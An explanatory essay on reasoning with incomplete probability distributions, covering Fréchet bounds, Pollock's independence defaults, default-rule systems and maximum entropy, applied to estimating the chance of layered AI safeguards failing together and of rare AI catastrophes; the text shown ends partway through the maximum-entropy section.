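# Reasoning with incomplete probabilities, and estimating the chance of unprecedented AI catastrophes

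## What is missing when a probability distribution is incomplete?

Probability theory describes how likely each event is with a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain), and it supplies rules for deriving some of these numbers from others. The rules only help someone who already has enough of the numbers, and people often do not. A doctor may know how reliable two tests are separately but not what to conclude when a patient tests positive on both. An engineer may know how often each part of a machine breaks but not how often several break together. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out several ways to reason in this situation, but they disagree about which to use.

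The question now matters for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call on developers to assess the risk of large-scale harm, including kinds of harm that have never occurred. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that these documents largely do not specify how to do so.

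### Basic terms

Suppose a commuter keeps a record for 100 days. It rained on 30 of them, the train was late on 20, and both happened on 12.

| | Train late | Train on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No rain | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the commuter treats these frequencies as probabilities, the probability of a late train is 0.2. The conditional probability of a late train given rain is 0.4, because the train was late on 12 of the 30 rainy days. The four inner cells make up a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the events under study (here 0.12, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.62, which add up to 1). These four numbers determine every other probability about rain and late trains. In an incomplete distribution, some of them are missing, or only limits on them are available.

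Two events are independent when the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Equivalently, learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Rain and late trains are not independent in this record, because 0.3 × 0.2 is 0.06 and the probability of both is 0.12.

A base rate is how often an event happens in a class of comparable cases, and it can matter more than the evidence about an individual case. Fitelson (2010), in *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, describes a man who tests positive for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 men of his age. The test is wrong for 1 in 1,000 men who have the disease and 1 in 1,000 who don't. Among 10,000 such men, the one who is ill will almost certainly test positive, but so will about 10 of the 9,999 who are healthy. About 10 of the 11 positive results are therefore false, so the man is about 90% likely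 to be healthy. Someone who knew the test's error rates but not the base rate could not calculate this probability.

### How little two probabilities settle

The philosopher John Pollock called the general difficulty the problem of sparse probability knowledge. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock 2007) introduces it with an example in which a proposition P has probability 0.7 and a proposition Q has probability 0.6. The rules of probability imply only that the probability of both being true is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

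For example, suppose P is true in 70 of 100 cases and Q is true in 60. Both can be true in at most 60 cases, because Q is true in only 60. Both must be true in at least 30, because P is false in only 30 cases, so at least 30 of the 60 cases where Q is true must be cases where P is also true.

The same reasoning works for any two probabilities p and q. The probability of both can never exceed the smaller of the two. For the lower limit, start from the probability that at least one is true, which is p + q minus the probability of both (adding p and q counts the shared cases twice). This cannot be more than 1, so the probability of both must be at least p + q − 1, and of course it cannot be negative. Hence:

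max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ prob(P and Q) ≤ min(p, q)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet inequalities. The cases can be arranged to reach either end of the range, so the two numbers alone cannot narrow it. Assuming independence would give a single value inside the range, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but independence does not follow from the two numbers.

Pollock observes that practitioners almost universally assume independence, often apologetically, because they could not finish their calculations otherwise. In his example, one plant builds 33% of Xians, a fictional make of car, and 85% of all Xians have power door locks. Of the Xians from that plant with power locks, 30% have a defective lock, compared with 1% of all other Xians. If plant and lock type are independent, 28% of Xians come from that plant and have power locks, and about 9% of all Xians have a defective lock. Without that assumption,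 the 28% could be anything from 18% to 33%, which puts the defect rate between roughly 6% and 11%. Wrongly assuming independence causes only a small error here, but it can cause a large one when the probabilities are very small, as the safeguards below will show.

Conditional probabilities can leave even more undetermined. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, imagines a patient called Bernard whose symptoms give him a 0.6 chance of having a certain disease. The chance is 0.7 for people with these symptoms who also test positive on one test, and 0.75 for those who test positive on another, unrelated test. Bernard tests positive on both. The rules of probability permit his chance to be anything from 0 to 1, although most people would expect it to be higher than 0.75. Patients who are positive on both tests may be a small part of each group, and the three figures are consistent with all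 of them having the disease or none of them. Pollock proposed a theory of default estimates that hold until contrary evidence appears.

### How much a complete distribution requires

Two yes-or-no propositions have four combinations, as in the commuter's table. Each further proposition doubles the number, because it can be true or false in every existing combination. So n propositions have 2^n combinations: 8 for three propositions, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, but the rest can vary separately.

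Pollock, taking up a point that the philosopher Gilbert Harman made in 1986, calculates that 300 propositions have about 10^90 combinations, more than the estimated 10^80 to 10^85 elementary particles in the universe. No person or computer could store a distribution over that many combinations, let alone gather the data for it, and Pollock considers 300 propositions far too few to describe many real problems.

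Bayesian networks are the standard way to avoid the storage problem. They are diagrams in which each proposition is a node, with arrows leading to it from its parents, the propositions it directly depends on. For every node, the modeller stores a small table with one probability for each combination of the parents. Where there is no arrow, the modeller assumes independence given the parents and stores nothing. If none of 300 propositions has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight entries and the whole network at most 2,400, which is manageable. The saving depends on each node having few parents, though. The table for a node with twenty parents would need about a million entries, and Jackson and colleagues list this kind of growth among the drawbacks of the networks proposed for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

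Pollock's example of a problem that these networks cannot solve has 300 numbered blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button makes a robot arm try to remove the corresponding block. Half of the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but it removes a greasy one with a probability of only 0.1 (0.01 in a later passage of the same paper, but the difference does not affect the argument). Each removed block earns $100, and each push costs $2. Looking at the table costs $1 and shows which blocks remain, but not which are greasy. The task is to find the best plan given 300 chances to push.

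Most people Pollock asked quickly found the solution, which is to push every button once and never look. A first push on any block succeeds with probability 0.55. A block that stays on after one push must be greasy, and another push will remove it with probability only 0.1, so a second push is always worse than a first push on another block. In a survey published in 2006, Pollock found that most AI planning programs of the time could not even represent the problem. In principle, the chance of removing block 17 might depend on which other blocks are still on the table. There are 2^300 possible sets of remaining blocks, and the chance for one set can't be derived from the chance for another using the rules of probability, so a Bayesian network would have to store a separate probability for each set.

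The problem as stated does not include the assumption that the blocks do not affect one another. A modeller who adds that assumption can write the whole problem as 300 tiny identical networks, which makes it small. This is surely what people do in their heads. But as Pollock points out in the later paper, a network makes probabilities easier to store, and its builder still has to know which things are independent.

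Intuition is not a safe guide to that, because two independence assumptions can each look harmless and still contradict each other. Pollock describes a town where only commercial buildings may be grey or have several storeys. Suppose it has 100 buildings, of which 50 are commercial, 20 are grey and 30 have several storeys. If colour and height are independent among all buildings, 6 buildings are both grey and multi-storey (20% of 30%, out of 100). If they are independent among commercial buildings, the number is 12 (40% of 60%, out of 50).

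### Three kinds of gap

A probability can be missing for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

**Nobody has measured the probability.** In Bernard's case, a hospital could measure it by following a few hundred patients who test positive on both tests and counting how many turn out to be ill. Where counting is impossible, analysts usually turn to expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert judgement for risks including alignment failures (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that have no historical record.

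**The probability is fixed but would take too much computation to find.** A finished language model is a definite mathematical function, so for a given way of choosing prompts, it has a definite probability of producing a particular harmful answer. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 words, and no one can run them all. Measuring more of the outside world would not help, since the information is already in the model.

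In logic, more computation may not be enough to fill in the missing probabilities. Pollock argues that the usual theory of rational belief demands probability 1 for every necessary truth. No real reasoner can comply, he says, because the logician Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can identify all such truths. Fitelson thinks this is unfair to the theory, which he reads as demanding certainty only about statements that are true by virtue of connecting words such as "and", "or" and "not". A reasoner can then be unsure of a harder mathematical truth without being inconsistent, although Fitelson grants that people sometimes miss the simple ones too. If he is right, it makes sense to assign a probability to the result of a calculation that nobody has finished.

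**Nobody has listed the outcome.** A joint distribution covers only the propositions that someone thought to include. If an analyst lists four ways a plant can fail, and makes their probabilities and the probability of no failure add up to 1, any fifth way gets probability zero without anyone deciding that it should. Jackson and colleagues regard this problem as the main difference between AI and the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and their possible failures are hard to list.

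### Three safeguards

A simple example shows how much can depend on a missing joint probability. Suppose a developer protects an AI system with three safeguards: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' accounts. The computer scientist Stephen Casper mentions similar safeguards in an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Suppose also that each safeguard fails in 1 of 100 attempts at misuse, an invented figure. We can't work out from these failure rates alone how often all three safeguards fail together.

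The limits for two events extend to three. The three safeguards cannot all fail more often than any one of them fails, so the highest possible probability is 1 in 100. The lowest is 0, because the safeguards might always fail on different attempts. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. In a million attempts, the safeguards might fail together 10,000 times, once or never, with the same three measured failure rates in each case. A weakness that the safeguards share would push the true figure towards the top of the range.

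Three yes-or-no events have eight possible combinations. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so seven numbers determine the whole distribution. The three failure rates supply three of these, and testing the safeguards in pairs would supply three more. Suppose the developer did this and found that every pair fails together once in 10,000 attempts, as expected under independence. The chance that all three fail could still be anything from zero to 1 in 10,000, and the top of that range is a hundred times the figure for full independence.

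### Rare AI catastrophes

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm caused by AI. To put a probability on one, a forecaster must specify how much harm counts, what it means for AI to have caused it, and by what date it must happen. Published definitions differ widely on all three. SB 53 covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The University of Queensland (2026) reported the views of a group of experts who used a much higher threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, uses an even higher one.

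| Source of estimate | Harm | Cause | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Each of 24 AI risks, taken separately | 5 years, with no action to reduce risk | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of at least 10% of the world's population | AI as the proximate cause | 12 months; 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
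| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of at least 10% of the world's population | Any | 12 months; 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.04%; 1.1%; 8.5%; 19% |

The first row is consistent with the others because it concerns a far smaller harm and assumes that nobody acts to prevent it. In the second row, changing only the time limit changes the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000. The cause also matters, and it can be hard to establish even after the event. Jackson and colleagues note that it is often difficult to tell how much of an incident was due to an AI system and how much to the people using it, and that the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role.

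Even with a fixed definition, all three gaps remain. No one has measured the frequency of such events, and in October 2026 the Harvard Gazette still described the first big AI-enabled tragedy as being in the future. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that Bayesian networks suit this situation because they do not need a history of catastrophes and can represent the conditions that would lead to one. That is true, but the numbers in the networks' tables must then come from somewhere else, and the paper describes them as experts' plausible ranges. The experts are partly estimating how a given model would behave across all the inputs it might receive, which is computable in principle but far from feasible in practice.

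A calculation can omit routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. It can also omit a known route if it has the wrong starting point. Casper expects that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. An attacker using a downloaded model doesn't have to get past the developer's filter or account monitoring, so the figure of 1 in a million, even if correct, would not apply to that attack.

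## When may a missing probability be filled in by default?

The figure of 1 in a million for all three safeguards failing together depended on assuming that their failures were independent. Several philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories of when one can reasonably fill in a missing probability with such an assumption, which value to assume, and when to drop the assumption.

### Conclusions that new information can overturn

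A valid deduction stays valid no matter what premises are added. If all penguins are birds and Pingu is a penguin, then Pingu is a bird, whatever else we learn about him. Most everyday reasoning is weaker. It relies on defeasible inferences, which are reasonable but can be overturned by further information even though their premises remain true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that practical life relies on generalizations that are true only "for the most part". In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found the same pattern in law, where exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one.

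A defeater is information that removes the support a defeasible inference gave to its conclusion. Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a warehouse worker sees a box that looks red and concludes that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as an inventory that lists the box as white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the link between the evidence and the conclusion, such as the discovery that red lamps make every box look red. This discovery is no evidence that the box is white, so if 20% of the boxes in the warehouse are red, the probability that this one is red goes back to 20%. The inventory could push it far below 20%.

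The same difference applies to safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, independence implies that they fail together once in 10,000. A test in which they failed together 50 times in 10,000 attempts would rebut that estimate. Learning that both run on the same underlying model would undercut it without showing what the right figure is.

Pollock did not think that the strength of a justification follows the rules of probability, partly because people freely infer "P and Q" from P and Q, although the combination can be less probable than either part. In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij rebuilds reasons and defeaters inside ordinary probability theory and accepts that such inferences can fail. For example, two witnesses may implicate two different suspects, which gives some support to each accusation but none to both together. One drawback is that his version counts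 something as a defeater only if it makes the premises impossible or reduces the probability of the conclusion to zero, so the red lamps, which leave a 20% chance, would not qualify.

### Counting the ways two groups can overlap

Pollock defends the presumption of independence with an argument about counting. Suppose someone secretly picks a subset of 10 million objects and asks how many it contains. "About 5 million" is a very good guess, because there are far more subsets of about that size than of any other. He calculates that 99% of all the subsets have sizes within 0.08% of 5 million.

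Overlaps between groups behave in the same way. Take 1,000 items, with one group of 700 and another of 600. The overlap can be anything from 300 to 600 items. Now keep the group of 700 fixed and consider every possible way of choosing the other 600. On average, 70% of the chosen items will be in the first group, so the average overlap is 0.7 × 600 = 420. The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives the spread:

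variance = 600 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1,000 − 600) / (1,000 − 1) ≈ 50

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 7, so roughly 95% of the possible choices have an overlap between 406 and 434. The average, 420, is exactly the overlap expected under independence. With a million items and the same shares, the standard deviation is only 0.02% of the total. The larger the set, the closer nearly all the choices are to independence.

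Pollock turns this into a rule of reasoning by treating a general probability, such as that of a Xian having a defective lock, as a proportion of the infinitely many physically possible cases. He assumes that proportions in infinite sets obey the same algebra as those in finite sets. It follows that among all pairs of properties with given probabilities, the proportion that are independent, to any desired accuracy, is 1. He then applies what he calls the statistical syllogism, which permits a defeasible conclusion about a single case from what is true of most cases. Since nearly all pairs of properties are independent, it is reasonable to presume that any particular pair is independent until we find a defeater.

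The theory also generates defeaters, because an estimate based on more information overrides one based on less. In the town puzzle, assuming independence among all buildings implied that 6 are both grey and multi-storey, while assuming it among the commercial half implied 12. Pollock's answer is 12, because that estimate also uses the fact that all the grey buildings and all the multi-storey ones are commercial. In general, if two properties have shares r and s of the whole, and both occur only within a class that has share g, the expected overlap is rs/g instead of rs. Here that is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.12.

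In another of his examples, 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80% are fish, so the default estimate is that 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%, of vertebrates are fish more than a year old. If we then learn that 20% of aquatic animals are more than a year old, the estimate rises to 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, because all fish are aquatic.

### Combining two sources of evidence

Bernard, the patient with two positive tests, needs a different rule. Let a be the base rate of the disease, r the probability of disease given a positive result on the first test, and s the probability given a positive result on the second. Pollock estimates the probability given both results as:

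Y = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

For example, suppose that 1% of people have a disease and that a positive result on either test alone raises the probability to 10%. Then Y = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.01) = 0.0099 / 0.018 = 0.55, so a person who tests positive on both is more likely than not to have the disease.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Assume that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among people who are ill, a positive result on one test does not change the chance of a positive result on the other, and that the same holds among people who are healthy. Bayes' rule then implies that each positive result multiplies the odds by its own fixed factor. The factor for the first test is r/(1 − r) divided by a/(1 − a), and the factor for the second is s/(1 − s)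 divided by a/(1 − a). Starting from the prior odds a/(1 − a) and multiplying by both factors gives:

odds = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r)(1 − s))

The probability is the top of the odds divided by the sum of the top and the bottom. That sum is rs(1 − a) + a(1 − r)(1 − s), which simplifies to a(1 − r − s) + rs, and dividing by it gives Pollock's formula. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. The first positive result multiplies them by 11, giving 1 to 9, and the second does the same, giving 11 to 9, which is a probability of 11/20, or 0.55.

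The mathematics is therefore ordinary Bayesian updating. Pollock adds a reason to presume conditional independence when nobody has checked it, which is again that nearly all arrangements have it. He does not presume that the tests are independent in the whole population, where a positive result on one makes a positive result on the other more likely because both respond to the disease.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If a disease has a base rate of 10% and each positive test on its own raises the probability to 40%, Pollock's rule gives 80% after two positive tests. Dempster's rule of combination, a popular method for merging data from several sensors, matches Pollock's rule only when the base rate is 50%. Here it would give about 31%, so a second positive test would appear to make the disease less likely.

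Pollock's arithmetic seems to slip on this point. For Bernard, with a base rate of 0.6 and test figures of 0.7 and 0.75, his formula gives 0.82. Pollock prints 0.875, which is the value for a base rate of 0.5. In *Joint Probabilities*, Pollock also describes ten sensors looking for an event with a base rate of 0.15. Six give a positive reading and four a negative one, and he puts the probability of the event at 0.25, which is again the value for a base rate of 0.5. With 0.15, the formula gives odds of about 2 million to 1 that the event is happening. Such confidence would be justified only if the errors of all ten sensors really were unrelated.

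Pollock tested the rule by using people as detectors. Thirteen subjects each looked for the words "box" and "cat" in 100 paragraphs of 100 words, with five seconds for each paragraph. For each of the 78 pairs of subjects, he took the paragraphs in which neither had seen a word and compared the share that really lacked it with the share the rule predicted. The ratio of the measured to the predicted share averaged 0.995, with a mean deviation of 0.013. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The words were absent from 60% and 65% of the paragraphs, which left little room for large errors, and people scanning a page separately have few reasons to make the same mistakes.

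The answer can change greatly if both tests are wrong about the same people. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have the disease. Each test detects 99 of the 100 and also wrongly flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy people, so 10% of those who test positive are ill, as in the first example. About 98 of the ill people will test positive twice if the errors are independent. The chance that someone who tests positive twice is ill also depends on how many healthy people test positive twice.

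| Healthy people flagged by the first test whom the second also flags | Healthy people positive on both | Probability of disease after two positives |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (conditional independence) | 80 | 55% |
| Half | 446 | 18% |
| All | 891 | 10% |

In the last row, some condition other than the disease sets off both tests, and the second test adds nothing. Pollock discusses several such failures of the rule. If two sensors both detect one subtype of an event more easily than another, the true probability is higher than the rule implies. Pollock's remedy is to apply the rule within each subtype and add up the results, which requires knowing the subtypes. The rule also fails when the two pieces of evidence are causes of the outcome rather than signs of it, and Y is then only an upper limit. For example, poisoning and shooting can each kill, but if we know that a victim was shot, the death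 is much weaker evidence of poison.

### Rules with exceptions

Often there are no numbers, only rules such as "birds fly" that people apply by default. Suppose the rules are that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds and penguins don't fly. A good theory should let us conclude that a penguin doesn't fly, even though it is a bird. Presumably it should also let us conclude that penguins have wings, and that red birds fly, since colour seems irrelevant.

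The philosopher Ernest Adams interpreted such rules as conditional probabilities very close to 1. On his account, a conclusion follows from a set of rules if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the rules' probabilities close enough to 1. Suppose each rule has a probability of at least 99%. Then at most 1% of penguins fly and at least 99% are birds, so at most 1/99 of the penguins that are birds can fly. The more specific rule therefore overrides the general one without any special provision. The rules also imply that penguins make up at most slightly more than 1% of birds, because otherwise more than 1% of birds would be flightless.

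But Adams's account is very cautious. Red birds might be a tiny share of all birds, and all of them could be flightless even if 99% of birds fly, so it does not follow that red birds fly, or that penguins have wings. Some linguists and philosophers also doubt that "birds fly" is a claim about proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that the sentence would remain true even if a freak accident left only flightless birds alive.

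System Z, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, goes further by assuming that everything is as normal as the rules permit. It first sorts the rules into levels, putting a rule in level 0 if some situation satisfies it without breaking any other rule. Both bird rules belong there, because a flying, winged bird that isn't a penguin satisfies them and breaks no other rule. The penguin rules go into level 1, because a penguin that is a flightless bird breaks "birds fly" and any other penguin breaks a penguin rule. A situation that breaks no rules has rank 0, and any other situation has a rank one higher than the highest level of rule it breaks. The conclusions are whatever holds in all the lowest-ranked situations that fit the facts.

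| Penguin that is a bird and is... | Rules it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flightless, with wings | Birds fly (level 0) | 1 |
| Flightless, without wings | Birds fly, birds have wings (both level 0) | 1 |
| Flying, with wings | Penguins don't fly (level 1) | 2 |

System Z concludes that penguins don't fly, because every flying penguin has a higher rank. It also concludes that red birds fly, because a flying red bird breaks no rule. But penguins with and without wings have the same rank, so it draws no conclusion about whether penguins have wings. Researchers call this the drowning problem. As *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013) explains for a closely related system, once penguins are exceptional birds in one respect, the system treats them as exceptional in all respects.

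*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows that a newer method, System W, avoids this by comparing all the rules that each case breaks instead of only the worst one. A wingless penguin breaks every rule that a winged penguin breaks, plus one more, so the winged penguin counts as more normal.

Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proposed another method, called random worlds, in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. It lists every possible world with a given number of individuals, where a world is one complete assignment of properties to them. It then discards the worlds that conflict with what is known, including statistics such as "nearly all birds fly". The probability of a statement is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true, as the number of individuals grows without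 limit and "nearly all" approaches 100%.

In the penguin case, nearly every penguin in every remaining world is flightless, so a given penguin almost certainly is. The result for wings comes from counting worlds. Suppose a world has 100,000 birds, of which 1,000 are penguins and 1,000 lack wings. Across all the ways of choosing which birds lack wings, the average number of wingless penguins is 10, and few choices differ much from that. So in most of these worlds, about 99% of penguins have wings, just like other birds. Pollock relies on the same effect. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, call it a concentration phenomenon, meaning that most of the worlds that fit the evidence closely resemble one another. They connect it to the rule of maximum entropy.

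| Conclusion | Adams | System Z | System W | Random worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins don't fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red birds fly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins have wings | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each further conclusion requires a stronger assumption about cases that nobody has described. Adams's conclusions hold for every distribution that makes the rules probable enough. The others can fail. For example, all four rules could still be true if penguins had no wings.

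### Updating on part of the evidence

Bayesians who learn something new are supposed to start from the probability of a hypothesis given all the evidence they already had, but few people know that probability. A doctor may know how often a disease occurs among patients with a certain symptom, but not among patients who also share this patient's medical history, job and everything else in the file.

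In *Defeasible Conditionalization*, the philosopher Paul Thorn proposes that someone who knows the probability of a hypothesis given part of their evidence may provisionally adopt it as their new probability. The inference is defeated if that part leaves out too much of what bears on the hypothesis. Suppose the probability of a diagnosis is 0.1 given a symptom alone and 0.9 given the symptom and a blood test. A doctor who has both should use 0.9, because the more inclusive evidence defeats the less inclusive. When someone has complete priors, the method gives the same answer as ordinary Bayesian updating.

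Specificity does not settle every conflict. Suppose the probability is 0.1 given the symptom and 0.9 given the blood test, and we have no figure for the two together. Neither piece of evidence includes the other, so *Defeasible Conditionalization* needs additional rules to determine which inferences survive. Pollock's Y rule would combine the two figures, but it needs a base rate. The rule gives 0.5 if the base rate is 0.5, but 0.9 if the base rate is 0.1, because the symptom then leaves the probability at its base rate and so provides no evidence.

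Thorn's method also works with ranges. If the only figure available is "between 0.2 and 0.4", the new probability has the same range. Unlike the counting methods, it never produces a number that the priors did not already contain. Thorn assumes that random worlds and similar methods can't be justified, because their answers depend on how a problem is described. For instance, if the vocabulary contains only the word "red", an object about which nothing is known is red in half of all worlds. If it contains "red", "green" and "blue" as the only three possible colours, the same object is red in a third of them.

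### Why should counting say anything about the actual world?

A natural objection to Pollock is that he tacitly assumes all subsets are equally likely. Pollock replies that he has proved his theorems and asks where the gap in the proof is. The theorems are about proportions, which come from counting members, and he thinks his critics confuse these with probability distributions.

This is a fair defence of the theorems, but even if nearly all pairs of properties are independent, the pairs people ask about may not be typical. Pollock notes that a probability of 1 allows infinitely many exceptions. Nearly all real numbers are irrational, for example, but the numbers people write down are mostly rational. He also concedes a similar point about a simpler default, that an unknown probability is 0.5. People usually ask how F relates to G because they suspect a connection, so the default is "almost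 invariably" defeated in the cases that interest them. The same could be true of independence. Engineers ask whether safeguards fail together because the safeguards protect the same system against the same attackers.

The statistical syllogism has a restriction meant to exclude unsuitable properties. Pollock says that no one has a good analysis of this restriction, and he assumes that his cases satisfy it. In *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, Spohn objects more broadly that Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning cannot justify its own basic rules of inference.

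Counting all arrangements equally also makes it impossible to learn from experience. If every subset of a set of 10 million objects is equally likely, each object has a 50% chance of belonging to the chosen subset, independently of the others. Someone who found that the first 9 million objects all belonged to it would still have to give the next one a probability of 50%. The random worlds method has the same problem when a knowledge base lists individual observations but no overall statistics.

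Pollock can answer that ordinary statistical induction first supplies the known frequencies, and that counting only fills in what the data leave open. In the example with 1,000 items, the figures of 700 and 600 come from data. Bacchus and his co-authors defend their method mainly by its results. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* tests it against the standards that earlier researchers set for default reasoning, and finds that it gives the answers people consider most appropriate. This is evidence that the method captures how people reason about familiar things like birds, but weaker evidence that its answers are true of unfamiliar things.

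### A common cause that nobody has observed

Suppose the three safeguards each fail in 1 of 100 attempts, and all the failures occur in the 5% of attempts written in languages that were rare in the training data. Each safeguard then fails in 20% of those attempts. If the failures are otherwise independent, all three safeguards fail in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of all attempts, or 1 in 2,500. This is 400 times the default estimate of 1 in a million.

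An analyst who knew about the languages would have a defeater and could make this calculation, but one who only suspects that the safeguards share some weakness would find it harder to defeat the presumption. Pollock holds that defeating it in this way requires identifying a specific class that contains all the failures. Knowing that some such class exists is not enough, because one always does (for instance, the attempts in which at least one safeguard fails). Thorn's rule about specificity does not help much either. If the more inclusive evidence supports only a wide range that includes the default, the two do not conflict and the rule leaves the default in place.

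Yet the suspicion should affect the estimate. If there is a 10% chance of a shared weakness like the one above, and the safeguards are otherwise independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 1 in a million plus 0.1 × 1 in 2,500, or about 1 in 24,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10% chance of a shared weakness.

The counting argument is also weaker for rare events. If three safeguards each fail on 10,000 of a million attempts, all three fail together on an average of one attempt. Around 37% of the possible arrangements have no such attempt, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. The estimated overlap of 420 in 1,000 was accurate to within a few per cent, but here the typical error is as large as the estimate. Pollock avoids the problem by counting over infinitely many possible cases, but that does little to help a developer who wants to know how many attacks will succeed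 this year.

Defenders of default reasoning can answer part of this well. They recommend presuming independence only when there is no information to the contrary, and Pollock explicitly accepts that causal connections can make it fail. Good evidence that a common cause is likely counts as such information. The analyst should then divide the cases, as Pollock recommends for sensors and as the calculation that gave 1 in 24,000 does. But that result depends almost entirely on the 10% chance of a shared weakness and on how serious the weakness would be, and neither number comes from counting arrangements. An analyst who never looks for a shared weakness will have no defeater and can go on presuming that the figure is 1 in a million.

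## Should the answer be one distribution or a range?

Presuming independence is one way to get a single number from incomplete information. The rule of maximum entropy does the same for many other kinds of information. Critics of maximum entropy prefer to keep every distribution that fits the evidence and report a range.

### The most even distribution

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the possible outcomes. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

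H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with partial information should use the highest-entropy distribution that fits that information. His 1968 paper *Prior Probabilities* describes this as the distribution that "assumes the least".

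His best-known example comes from lectures he gave in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces it. The tosses of a die have averaged 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die, and we know nothing else. What is the probability of each number on the next toss?

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. Half of the die's tosses might land on 4 and half on 5 (1 bit of entropy), or 30% might land on 1 and 70% on 6 (0.88 bits). Calculus shows that the distribution with the highest entropy has probabilities that grow by a constant factor from each number to the next. Only a factor of about 1.449 gives an average of 4.5.

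| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.58 bits |
| Highest entropy with an average of 4.5 | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 2.33 bits |

The same rule produces independence when we know only two separate probabilities. Take Pollock's propositions P and Q, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and let x be the unknown probability of both. The probability of P alone is then 0.7 − x, that of Q alone is 0.6 − x, and that of neither is x − 0.3. Entropy is highest where its slope with respect to x is zero, which happens when:

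x(x − 0.3) = (0.7 − x)(0.6 − x)

The x² terms cancel, leaving x = 0.42, which is 0.7 × 0.6.

| Probability of both | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.30 |

Jaynes concludes that, in general, we should not assume a correlation we have no information about, because doing so would lower the entropy. If we do have that information, such as how often one outcome follows another, the maximum-entropy rule preserves it.

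For the three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts, Jaynes's maximum entropy rule again gives a 1 in a million chance that all three fail together. The rule cannot use a vague suspicion that they share a weakness, because it only works with "testable" information, meaning that we can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. The statement that all three fail together at least once in 100,000 attempts is testable. Given that statement, the rule would give exactly 1 in 100,000, the permitted value closest to independence.

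### Why choose the most even one?

Jaynes's main argument is based on counting. Suppose 1,000 tosses of the die average 4.5. Many tallies of ones, twos and so on have this average, and each can occur in many orders. The tally with the highest entropy can occur in the most orders. A tally whose entropy is only 0.02 bits per toss lower can occur in about 2^(1,000 × 0.02), or a million, times fewer orders. Pollock's argument for presuming independence relies on the same effect.

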